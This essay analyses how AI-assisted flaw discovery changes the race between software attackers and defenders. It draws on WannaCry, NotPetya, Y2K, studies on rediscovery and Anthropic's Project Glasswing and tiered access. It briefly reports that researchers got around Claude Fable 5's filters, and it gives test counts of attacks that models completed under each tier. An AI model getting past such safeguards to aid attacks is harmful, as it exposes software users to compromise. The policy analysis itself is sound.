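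On the day of the attack, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it for a few dollars, and this turned out to stop the worm, because the program shut itself down whenever the address answered. Many owners who still had not patched escaped damage because the attackers made this mistake and Hutchins was curious about the address.

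NotPetya arrived 46 days after WannaCry, which had made front pages worldwide. Its makers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file taxes, so a company could let it in by following the standard advice to install updates. Inside a network, it used EternalBlue and a related exploit to infect machines without the March fix. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, including fully patched ones, so one neglected computer could bring down an otherwise well-kept network. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

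The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

A fix was available on 14 March, but attackers still succeeded twice, with WannaCry and then NotPetya, because many organisations had not installed it. The episode supports Murphy and Stone's argument about slow organisations more directly than any test of an AI model could. It is also evidence against the hope that a major scare will end the delay. WannaCry was about as large a scare as the industry had ever had, yet 46 days later there were still enough unpatched machines for NotPetya to exploit.

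AI changes two conditions of the 2017 attacks. EternalBlue was rare, the work of one of the best-funded hacking organisations in the world, and other attackers got it only through a theft. Owners also had a month between the fix and the public exploit, because the stolen tool took time to become useful. AI can now turn a fix into an exploit within a day, so owners might not get that month again. Newer products, however, can be both tougher and easier to update. The leaked version of EternalBlue did not work on Windows 10, and computers running it escaped WannaCry almost entirely. Few attacks spread by themselves as WannaCry did. An exploit does damage more slowly if the victim has to open a file or the attacker has to guess a password first.

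### The year 2000 problem

Starting in the 1950s, programmers often stored years as two digits to save space. A program that subtracted a birth year of 65 from a current year of 99 got 34, the correct age. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Nobody could be sure how many programs did this or what they controlled. Some experts warned of failures in power grids, banks, telephone networks and air traffic control, and some families stored food and water.

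To prepare for the year 2000, governments and companies searched their programs line by line, replaced old machines, and ran tests with the clocks set forward. Estimates of the worldwide cost commonly start at about $300 billion, of which the United States spent around $100 billion. When the date came, the failures were small compared with the gloomiest forecasts. The Pentagon lost the ability to process images from some of its spy satellites for several hours. Monitoring equipment at a Japanese nuclear plant failed, without danger to the public. In Sheffield, in northern England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

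People have argued ever since about whether the spending was necessary. The critics' best evidence is that Italy and South Korea, which started late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, also came through without serious trouble. So did many small businesses and schools that had done little. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded from such comparisons that much of the spending was a waste, and that organisations could have fixed many programs after they failed.

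Defenders of the spending answer that the laggards had some protection, because they ran many of the same programs as everyone else and the makers of those programs had repaired them for all their customers. Countries that started late could also use what the early ones had learned, and some relied less on computers. The US Senate's special committee on the problem concluded in 2000 that the work had averted a crisis. Both sides can be partly right, since the same budgets paid for repairs to banks' central ledgers and to office fax machines, and the critics have a good case about the fax machines.

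The dispute has lasted because a quiet outcome is what both sides would have predicted. Let *p* be the probability, before the event, that the danger is real, and *w* the probability that things stay quiet even though it is real. Suppose a false alarm always ends quietly. After a quiet outcome, the probability that the danger was real is

*p* × *w* ÷ (*p* × *w* + 1 − *p*)

A quiet outcome is very strong evidence against a danger when nobody made repairs, but almost worthless as evidence if the repairs were thorough. For someone who starts with *p* at 50%, if the repairs were thorough enough that a real danger would have passed quietly nine times in ten, the quiet outcome lowers *p* only to 47%. If nobody repaired anything, and a real danger would have passed quietly one time in twenty, *p* falls to about 5%.

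What happened after SATAN's release is evidence against the alarm it caused. Farmer's survey showed that a large share of prominent sites had not made their repairs, so repairs cannot explain why 1995 and 1996 stayed fairly calm. The year 2000 settles little, because testing whether repairs prevented failures would require a group that made none and did not benefit from anyone else's. Software was so widely shared that almost no such group existed.

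RUSI's commentary on AI and hacking also draws on a prediction that had not come true. It notes that two analysts at the research institute RAND announced in 1993 that cyberwar was coming, and that about twenty years later the scholar Thomas Rid argued that it had never happened and probably never would. This argument has some force, because nobody spent those twenty years repairing the world's computers as thoroughly as people did before 2000. But it applies only to war. NotPetya wasn't war in Rid's sense, and it still cost more than $10 billion. Anyone who took the absence of cyberwar to mean that alarm about hacking was generally overblown would have been badly prepared for it.

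The year 2000 problem also differed from the present one in ways that made it easier to fix. It had a deadline that no manager could postpone. No attacker was looking for systems that people had missed, and fixing one bank's software did not show anyone how to attack another's. AI-assisted attackers can act at any time, and they can study every fix to learn how to attack systems that lack it. If organisations nevertheless patch much faster in 2027 and little damage follows, some people will say that the alarm of 2026 was false. To test that claim, investigators would have to compare organisations that patched quickly with those that didn't.

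### Finding flaws and installing fixes

The evidence mostly supports the view that installing fixes mattered more than finding flaws, with one exception and one complication. The events of 2017 are the strongest support. Before the harm began, the flaw had been found, the maker had published a fix, and officials had told the NHS to install it, so better discovery would not have helped the hospitals. The year 2000 problem also fits this view, because the flaw was well known and the work was to change millions of programs in time, though this case doesn't show that the work was needed.

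Fuzzing is the exception to the lesson about installation. Discovery decided the outcome there because OSS-Fuzz could find mistakes before the software shipped. The lesson therefore applies to software already in use, which is where nearly all the old flaws found by Project Glasswing were. Finding more of those flaws also means that owners have more updates to install.

After SATAN's release in 1995, thousands of fixes went uninstalled but little harm followed, apparently because few people then had both the skill and a reason to attack. Most owners could leave systems unpatched without serious consequences, as Equifax did for years before 2017. How long owners can keep doing so depends on how many attackers have a working exploit, which is the number AI seems most likely to raise.

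## Whether AI searches use up the supply of flaws

Fixing a flaw hurts attackers only if they would have found it too. Even then, it hurts them little if they have plenty of others to use, so fixing flaws matters more when they are scarce enough for each fix to noticeably reduce the supply. *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (Schneier, 2015) relays the security researcher Dan Geer's 2015 proposals for estimating how many flaws software contains.

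### The dispute before AI

The best-known argument against hunting for flaws dates from 2004 and comes from Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* Publishing a flaw along with its fix has a definite cost, because attackers learn about it and break into machines whose owners have not updated. Keeping quiet costs nothing if no attacker ever finds the flaw. If an attacker does find it, there is a period of private attacks before anyone notices, followed by the same public attacks. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

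*p* × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

where *p* is the probability that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw. Suppose, as an illustration, that private attacks would cost $1 million and public ones $4 million. Then publishing pays only if *p* is above 80%.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla checked whether people found fewer flaws in a version of a program as it aged, as they should if they were using up the supply. Rescorla took the flaws from a US government database and dated each one from the release of the earliest version that contained it. Four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, showed no clear decline. When flaws were grouped by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data exaggerated any decline, and even then hunters would have needed roughly two and a half to three and a half years to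 find half the flaws. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show that hunting for flaws was worth the effort.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, thought the database was at fault because it did not reliably show when a flaw had entered a program. They used the OpenBSD project's own record of code changes instead. People reported 140 flaws in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of these were already present in the version the study began with. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model based on the time between reports, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the flaws in that starting version.

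The supply of flaws in OpenBSD did shrink, but slowly, since half of the old flaws that people reported took at least 2.6 years to find. OpenBSD's developers were also unusually concerned with security, and the study could not measure how many people were looking for flaws. Such an estimate depends on future searches resembling past ones. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD must have been in the code for most of the study, but nobody reported it.

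### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies in 2017 measured rediscovery more directly. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private exploit-writing group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stock over 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

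Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the low overlap, and both may be true. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely pick the same one, or so hard to find that a second searcher seldom finds what the first did. If flaws are hard to find, AI can make them easier for both attackers and defenders to find, which would raise the overlap. If flaws are plentiful, better tools will not make them scarce until someone has searched most of the code.

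Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured how often different people reported the same flaw to a software maker. In a set of more than 2,600 flaws, the overall rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system. For both products, more than 60% of the repeat reports came within a month of the first. They cite an earlier study of Microsoft's bulletins that found a rate of just under 8%.

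Attackers and defenders may find fewer of the same flaws in software that people have already searched thoroughly. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a model in which they share 9% of the flaws they find in young software and 0.8% in mature products. Katie Moussouris, who presented the model years before language models could search for flaws, concluded that paying for better automated search tools reduces attackers' stocks of flaws much faster than paying for individual flaws, especially in mature products.

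None of these studies could count all the flaws that attackers kept secret, so the real overlap was probably higher than they found. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government stockpiles worry about rivals who find the same flaw and say nothing. The blogger hboeck objects that calculating the true overlap rate would require access to every group's secret finds. Even if the overlap was twice Android's rate, attackers would have kept more than half of the flaws they found.

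### Why equal progress can help attackers first

When people looked for flaws by hand, each side covered a small part of the world's code, so defenders rarely found the flaws that attackers had found. Chauvin calls this "sparse" search, and calls a search that covers most of the code "dense". AI makes dense search possible for the first time because it avoids the labour of setting up a fuzzer for each part. In the extreme case, defenders find everything and attackers have no zero-days left.

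A simple formula shows what happens in between. Suppose a body of software contains *N* flaws, attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders find and fix a share *d*. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that only attackers know is

*N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

The table uses an invented total of 1,000 flaws.

| Share attackers find | Share defenders find | Flaws attackers keep |
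|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 47.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 250 |
| 80% | 80% | 160 |
| 95% | 95% | 47.5 |
| 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 80% | 5% | 760 |

If both sides improve equally, attackers' stock of usable flaws grows more than fivefold before it shrinks, and it returns to its starting size only when each side finds 95% of the flaws. The stock grows at first because defenders find little, so nearly everything attackers find is new to defenders. It shrinks once defenders find most flaws, because attackers then mostly find ones that are already fixed. The same steady progress can therefore produce both the dangerous transition and the safer long run forecast in the earlier sections.

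If defenders get a head start and find 80% of the flaws while attackers still find 5%, attackers are left with only 10. To get back to the 47.5 they started with, attackers would have to find almost 24% of all the flaws. The last row shows the opposite case, in which attackers get the better tools and defenders hardly search.

The formula also weakens Rescorla's argument. When attackers find only 5% of the flaws, raising the defenders' share from 5% to 80% takes 37.5 flaws away from them. When attackers find 80%, the same increase takes away 600. AI raises what Rescorla calls *p*, the chance that an attacker will find the flaw anyway. But it also makes publishing a fix riskier, because attackers can now turn the fix into an exploit within a day. Searching for flaws therefore makes more sense than it did in 2004, provided that owners install the fixes.

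Earlier mathematical work found a similar pattern. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) modelled attacks through undiscovered flaws and concluded that as both sides invest more, attackers benefit when spending is low and defenders benefit when it is high. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a set of models from CSET, found that better flaw discovery could help attackers more than defenders, but installing patches faster could matter more than automating either exploits or patches.

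The formula treats a flaw that both sides find as harmless, which is true only if defenders find it first. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats each flaw as a race. If attackers find flaws at rate *r* and defenders at rate *m*, the usual result for such a race is that attackers win with probability

*r* ÷ (*r* + *m*)

Doubling both rates leaves this probability unchanged, so a tool that helps both sides equally shortens the races without changing each side's chance of winning. A head start improves one side's chances. For example, if defenders need three months on average to find a given flaw, a six-month head start lets them find about 86% of such flaws before attackers begin. In the model, attackers may also be deterred from searching if defenders will probably find the flaw first or repair the damage quickly.

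### When both sides use similar tools

All the figures in the table assume that the two searches are independent. If each side finds half of the 1,000 flaws, attackers keep 250 under that assumption, but they would keep none if both sides found the same half and 500 if the halves were completely different. A reader of Schneier's 2015 post argued more generally that fixing flaws can work even when they are plentiful and fail even when they are scarce, depending on whether defenders find the same ones as attackers.

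The overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find matters less once defenders have searched thoroughly. If defenders fix 80% of 1,000 flaws, attackers are left with at most 200, however well they choose where to look.

Chauvin expects that two sides using the same model on the same code would find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders. Some researchers now publish flaws at once, without giving the maker the usual 90 days, because they think any AI can find what one AI has found (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

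AISLE, the company behind the small-model tests, has since examined something close to that claim. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten inexpensive models to find 95 flaws that AISLE's AI system had already discovered in eight open-source projects. The models received the vulnerable files but no description of the flaws. Each model searched four times with some background notes on the code and four times without. Another model graded each report without being told which model had written it, and gave credit only if the report identified the same code, cause, method of attack and consequence.

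The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four searches. All ten models together found 85. Their findings overlapped much more than people's did in the 2017 studies, but the test made the task easier by specifying which files to read. An attacker starting with a whole project would have to choose among thousands of files.

The models also differed more than the slogan "any AI can" implies. With the background notes, every model found the same 21 flaws, and no model found 11 others. Eighteen of the 21 were in programs written in JavaScript or PHP, which many websites use. Nine of the 11 were in C, which much of the internet's older infrastructure uses. Results also varied between searches by the same model, and on average one search found 68% of what four searches found.

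These differences help whichever side searches with more models. One search by each of four models found an expected 68 flaws, slightly more than four searches by the best model. Twelve searches split among three cheap models found 70 for $66, while the best model's four searches cost $128. Defenders who run one tool once leave many flaws for an attacker with another tool to find. They can afford to run several at these prices, but someone has to check the other suspected problems the models reported, roughly two or three for each flaw they rediscovered.

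### How thorough the searches have been

Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, probably found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. Chauvin reasons that nobody had looked for flaws in most of these programs before, and that severe flaws are usually easy to spot once someone reads the right code. The exceptions include errors that depend on the exact timing of events, the use of memory after a program has released it, and weaknesses in encryption design.

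Chauvin calls this a best guess, and some evidence suggests it is too high for certain flaws. In Anthropic's test on known logic bugs, Claude Mythos 5.2 found several that Claude Mythos 5 had missed. If each new model can find types of flaws that the last one missed, defenders have to search the same code again with every generation, and attackers get another chance each time.

Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes a study of cheaper tools by the security company Forescout. Forescout built a system around generally available Claude models and ran it on ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Code scanners first marked suspicious places, using 32 rules that the researchers had derived from earlier investigations. AI agents then judged whether an attacker could reach each place. Finally, the system tried to run the software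 and trigger the problem, and people could step in to guide it.

Of the system's 362 initial findings, 99 were real flaws, 66 of them new. Using the models cost about $1,200 to $2,300. The analysis took about 10 hours and checking the results took about 80, compared with roughly nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project on similar software. But the system found only 33 (40%) of the 82 known flaws that Forescout used for comparison. It did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic and worse on logic or design mistakes.

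The same numbers allow a rough version of a method that Geer suggested in 2015, which biologists use to count frogs in a pond. They catch and mark some frogs, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. Here the known flaws are the marked frogs. If the AI system found 40% of the known flaws, perhaps it found 40% of all flaws. Since it found 99, the total would be

82 × 99 ÷ 33 = 246

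The known and newly found flaws total 148, which would leave about 100 undiscovered. The true total may be higher than estimated, because flaws that are easy for one searcher tend to be easy for another and the system's rules came from earlier finds. It may also be lower, because three of the ten stacks were not in the earlier project and new flaws there may have inflated the estimate. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that one cheap AI search finds nearly all the flaws.

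It does not contradict Chauvin's estimate, which concerns a stronger model and different code. The two figures may describe the two sides fairly well for a time, with defenders using the strongest models and attackers using cheaper ones. If defenders find 75% of 1,000 flaws and attackers find 40%, attackers keep 100, about twice the 47.5 they held when both sides found 5%. Having better models would then not be enough for defenders to keep the attackers' stock from growing, unless the two sides found many of the same flaws.

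Other systems score much higher on prepared tests. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports that its system found 36 of the 40 flaws in a set from the final of AIxCC, a US government competition for AI security tools, while Claude Code, a general coding agent, found 26. The specialised system also found nine of the 12 flaws that most competing teams had missed. The gap shows how much the system around the model adds. But a score on a prepared list is weak evidence about the flaws nobody has found, and in Forescout's study the same kind of technology missed most of the known flaws in real network software.

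Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, argue from history that the supply of flaws will run down. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, attributes the surge in published flaws to AI working through decades of old code, and expects the numbers to level off and decline once that backlog is gone and developers check new code with AI. The precedent is the format string flaw, in which a program treats a user's text as instructions for printing. Hinton reports that researchers recognised this type in 2000, found more and more examples until 2005, and then found fewer. Talos adds that AI has not found any new type of flaw, which suggests that it is using up flaws of known types more quickly.

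The forecast is plausible but gives no date. The precedent, format string flaws, took five years to peak and involved a single type of mistake, while AI is finding many types at once. Microsoft's monthly count of published flaws was still rising in October 2026. That does not refute the forecast, because a peak can be recognized only afterwards, but nobody can yet point to a decline.

Most code may never have had a serious AI search. In late October Jay Gazlay, an official at CISA, said that nearly every program he had seen without a formal proof of safety turned out to have "a tremendous number of vulnerabilities", according to MeriTalk. He also said that most flaws can safely be ignored, because attackers cannot reach them or would gain little. If only a small share of flaws are useful to attackers, defenders may find all of those long before they find every flaw.

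Some flaws stay useful to attackers even after defenders find them. Forescout's team also examined a wireless access point whose maker had gone out of business, and found seven flaws specific to it, including an administrator password that nobody can change. With no maker left to write a fix, *d* is effectively zero for that device, and any flaws attackers find in it remain exploitable.

### New code

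Programmers keep adding flaws while others remove them. Even in OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 reported flaws entered the code during the study. One early update had 33 reported flaws per million new or changed lines, compared with 8.6 in the version the study started with. Ozment and Schechter caution that this update added security features, which attract more scrutiny. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became safer with age, but their current developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

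AI may cause new flaws to appear faster by making software cheaper to write. Murphy and Stone cite the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects "a larger number of more complex products to defend" but also thinks AI may help people design safer ones.

The supply therefore does not have to run out, even if defenders search all the time. Suppose programmers add *k* flaws a month and defenders remove a share *h* of the remaining flaws each month. The number of flaws settles where additions and removals balance, at

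*k* ÷ *h*

If a program gains 20 new flaws a month and 10% of its existing flaws are removed each month, the number of flaws settles at 200, whether it started at 100 or 10,000. If AI raises the removal rate to 40%, the number settles at 50. But if AI also triples the amount of code, and new flaws triple with it, the number settles at 150, which wipes out much of the gain.

Searching before release lowers *k* instead. If makers caught 80% of those 60 new flaws before release, 12 a month would get through and the number would settle at 30. Rescorla's objection to publishing flaws does not apply to these fixes, because they leave no patch gap. It is uncertain how many makers will pay for such searches, but that number will affect the long-run supply of flaws more than how quickly AI searches the old code.

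## Who gets the strongest tools, and how soon others follow

Defenders who get a strong model months before attackers do can fix many flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first. Since April 2026 Anthropic has tried to create such a head start by giving its most capable models only to chosen organisations. The benefit depends on how many flaws those organisations fix before attackers can get a comparable model from another source.

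### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the project with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code, examine compiled programs, and run test attacks on systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Several partners had already been using the model for weeks.

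On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It favoured organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency also got access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that in August the company put the successor model into Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes.

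On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which checks who applicants are and then loosens the filters on Anthropic's models for them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access. To test them, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage attacks five times each under different settings.

| Access | Who qualifies | Work it allows | Attacks completed |
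|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Anyone | Reviewing and repairing one's own code | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, some individual researchers | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test security | Authorised simulated attacks | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized Access | A few organisations, reviewed with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | 67.6%, the rate without filters |

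The filters separated the tiers well in this test, although four attacks got through under Defense Access. A determined attacker would also look for a way around the filters, as Amazon researchers did with Claude Fable 5 in June.

### How much of it was fixed

Anthropic first gave a figure in April, saying that software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws its model had found. Later reports count different things. Anthropic calls each suspected flaw in open-source software a "candidate" until someone has checked it. It keeps a public ledger of the findings it has begun to process and a separate dashboard of totals.

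| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic counted | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Potential flaws found by Anthropic | Under 1% |
| 22 May | 23,019 open-source candidates, of which maintainers had received 1,596 | 97 |
| September | 26,153 open-source candidates | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard |
| 6 October | At least 129,000 verified flaws found by partners, and 5,500 by Anthropic | Over 9,300 |
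| 2 November | 37,966 open-source candidates, of which maintainers had received about 5,100 | 217 in the ledger |

In May, the delay began with checking the candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates and confirmed 1,726, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had sent maintainers 467 of the confirmed flaws, plus 1,129 unchecked reports to projects that asked for them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, gives three reasons for the small number of fixes: most maintainers were still within the 90 days Anthropic allows them, some had probably made repairs without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

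Companies that repair their own code moved faster than open-source projects. Customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a company can assign its own staff to a fix, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers who receive reports from strangers.

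The October total of 129,000 flaws mostly covers such companies, but it comes from only 33 reports. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that fewer than half of them gave the number of flaws patched, often because repairs were still under way. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* counts more than 9,300 patches, about 7% of the flaws found. The true share is probably higher, since the partners who gave no number had presumably fixed some flaws too. Anthropic expects the project's real impact to be at least five times greater than the survey shows, but it extrapolated that estimate from the partners who answered.

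The November figures look far worse. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, has tracked the ledger since it opened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates between September and November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. Garrity calls this a "staggering failure".

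That judgement rests partly on an unfair comparison. Dividing 217 fixes by 37,966 candidates gives 0.6%, but maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The ledger shows fixes for about 4% of the roughly 5,100 findings they had received. Even that is probably too low, because VulnCheck counted 442 CVE numbers credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and CVE entries usually appear once a fix exists. In September the dashboard showed 421 patches while the ledger showed 202, and Garrity (2026) could not reconcile the two figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

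The glossary on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard defines a "duplicate" as a finding of the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings, and it puts flaws that outsiders already knew about under "withdrawn". The ledger's jump from two duplicates to about 1,670 therefore shows that Anthropic's scans repeat themselves. Garrity also takes the jump as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, but it is little evidence of that. The 18 findings that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic told them are better evidence of rediscovery, though the number is smaller.

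Some of Garrity's other criticisms are better supported. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The gap was much smaller in April, when outside specialists mostly agreed with the model's ratings. Anthropic reported 94.2% of findings as real in November, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, so it overstates how many new and useful reports maintainers receive. Schneier complained after the May report that outsiders could not check such figures because Anthropic would not release the details (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic says the details would help attackers until users have installed the fixes.

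Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and checked about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic then launched OSS Scanner, which lets open-source maintainers request scans and check the results without waiting for its staff, but leaves that work to volunteers. Curl's team rejected 19 of the 34 scanner reports it published, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had nine still to assess. Curl is an extreme case because other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly, but any project that has cleaned up its code will also get few real flaws and many false ones.

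When Anthropic (2026) announced new programmes for infrastructure and open-source software on 8 October, it wrote that Glasswing's partners had used their head start to find many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Releasing a strong model with filters

Glasswing was one way to control access, and filters were another. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Mythos Preview, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5, relying on filters that passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Someone then found a way around the filters, and a temporary shutdown followed, which suggests that Anthropic's earlier caution was justified.

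Filters can still slow attackers down after someone finds a way around them. An attacker has to keep the trick working while Anthropic repairs the filter, and risks losing their account. Filters also block defenders. By October, the generally available Claude models blocked most cybersecurity work, but users could still search their own code for flaws.

OpenAI also limits who can use some of its hacking tools. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* reports that the company introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised for security work, and first tested it with selected partners. Such limits work only while every company with a comparable model imposes them, since one unrestricted release would give attackers similar abilities.

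### Measuring the head start

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Epoch AI's review implies similar timing. If Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in April, the trend should reach its level in about November 2026. Epoch AI's range of three to 13 months ahead would put that date between July 2026 and May 2027.

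The length of the head start also depends on when each defender got access. The table uses Anthropic's own forecast.

| Defenders | Access from | Head start if rivals catch up in December 2026 | Head start if rivals catch up in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 or so organisations | 7 April | 8 months | 14 months |
| About 150 more, including power, water and health care | 2 June | 6 months | 12 months |
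| Vetted applicants to the October programme | 6 October | 2 months | 8 months |

The large software makers at the top of the table have had time to search much of their code. A regional hospital that joined in October may have had only two months. These head starts are upper limits when attackers can use several models, because a weaker model may already find some of the same flaws.

Anthropic now expects flaws to stay secret for less time. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company sees different people finding the same flaw more often as models improve. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, and other flaws after 45 days. It is giving maintainers who have already missed the old deadline 30 more days before it publishes their flaws. Fixes for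 infrastructure and internet standards can take longer by agreement.

Anthropic gives up secrecy to make patching more urgent. If attackers would soon find a flaw anyway, waiting three months mainly leaves users unaware of the danger. But if a maintainer still has no fix after 30 days, publishing the flaw ends whatever head start defenders had left.

Open-weight models matter more than rival companies' products because their makers cannot filter requests or close accounts once people have downloaded the models. In April, Lambert estimated that open models usually reproduce a capability six to 18 months after it appears inside a closed laboratory. By that estimate, an open model would match Mythos Preview between roughly October 2026 and October 2027. With AISI's shorter lag for hacking tasks, the range is August to November 2026.

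Open models' record on general ability supports both ranges. SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware and model research firm, combined several tests into one score and found that open models did not match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, until July 2024. They matched GPT-4o by December 2024, about seven months after its release. But a combined score can hide differences between skills. Brand and Lambert complain in a podcast that each side in these arguments picks the benchmarks that suit it, so the same new model can look level with the best closed models or a year behind them.

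There are also reasons to expect the gap to widen. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese open-model developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. With less computing power, a company can run fewer experiments and must train smaller models. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expected American developers of closed models to pull clearly ahead, despite strong results from recent open models.

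Zhipu's own results on hacking tests suggest that having less money has not delayed it for long. By June 2026, its GLM-5.2 had skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, according to CAISI. It is unclear how much this narrowed the gap with Mythos Preview in finding flaws. According to Anthropic, Firefox's makers found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as they had with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier, though part of the difference may come from heavier use of the newer model. Opus 4.6 had been far behind Mythos Preview in writing exploits, so Mythos Preview's lead over GLM-5.2 in that skill lasted into the summer.

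In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which Interconnects called the strongest open-weight model so far. Interconnects also noted that China's leader, Xi Jinping, committed the country's AI industry to open source the same week. AISI's tests that month still put the best open-weight models level with closed models that predate Mythos Preview. Open models therefore had not matched Mythos Preview by midsummer, when AISI's range of dates for a match had already passed and Lambert's had only just begun. They could still match it by December.

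Lambert had become less sure by the autumn, and on 30 October, after a week of critical flaws in widely used software, he published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert (2026)). Whether a Chinese laboratory releases a model as strong as Mythos Preview may also depend on Beijing. In *Kimi and Xi*, Zhang, Zakaria and Ottinger discuss three possible policies: letting companies release what they like, setting up a Chinese version of Glasswing, or nationalising the laboratories. Xi's speech favours the first, but a government may change its mind when its own hospitals and banks run the same vulnerable software.

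### Whether downloading a model is enough

Anyone who downloads a published model still has to run it. In April Lambert guessed in Interconnects that Mythos Preview had around eight trillion parameters, compared with about one trillion for the largest open models. By his rough estimate, running a model that size would take on the order of 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, and it might still be slow. A model also needs a program that supplies tools and keeps it on task, and nobody outside Anthropic knew how much of Mythos Preview's success came from that program. Lambert concluded that such a model would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager".

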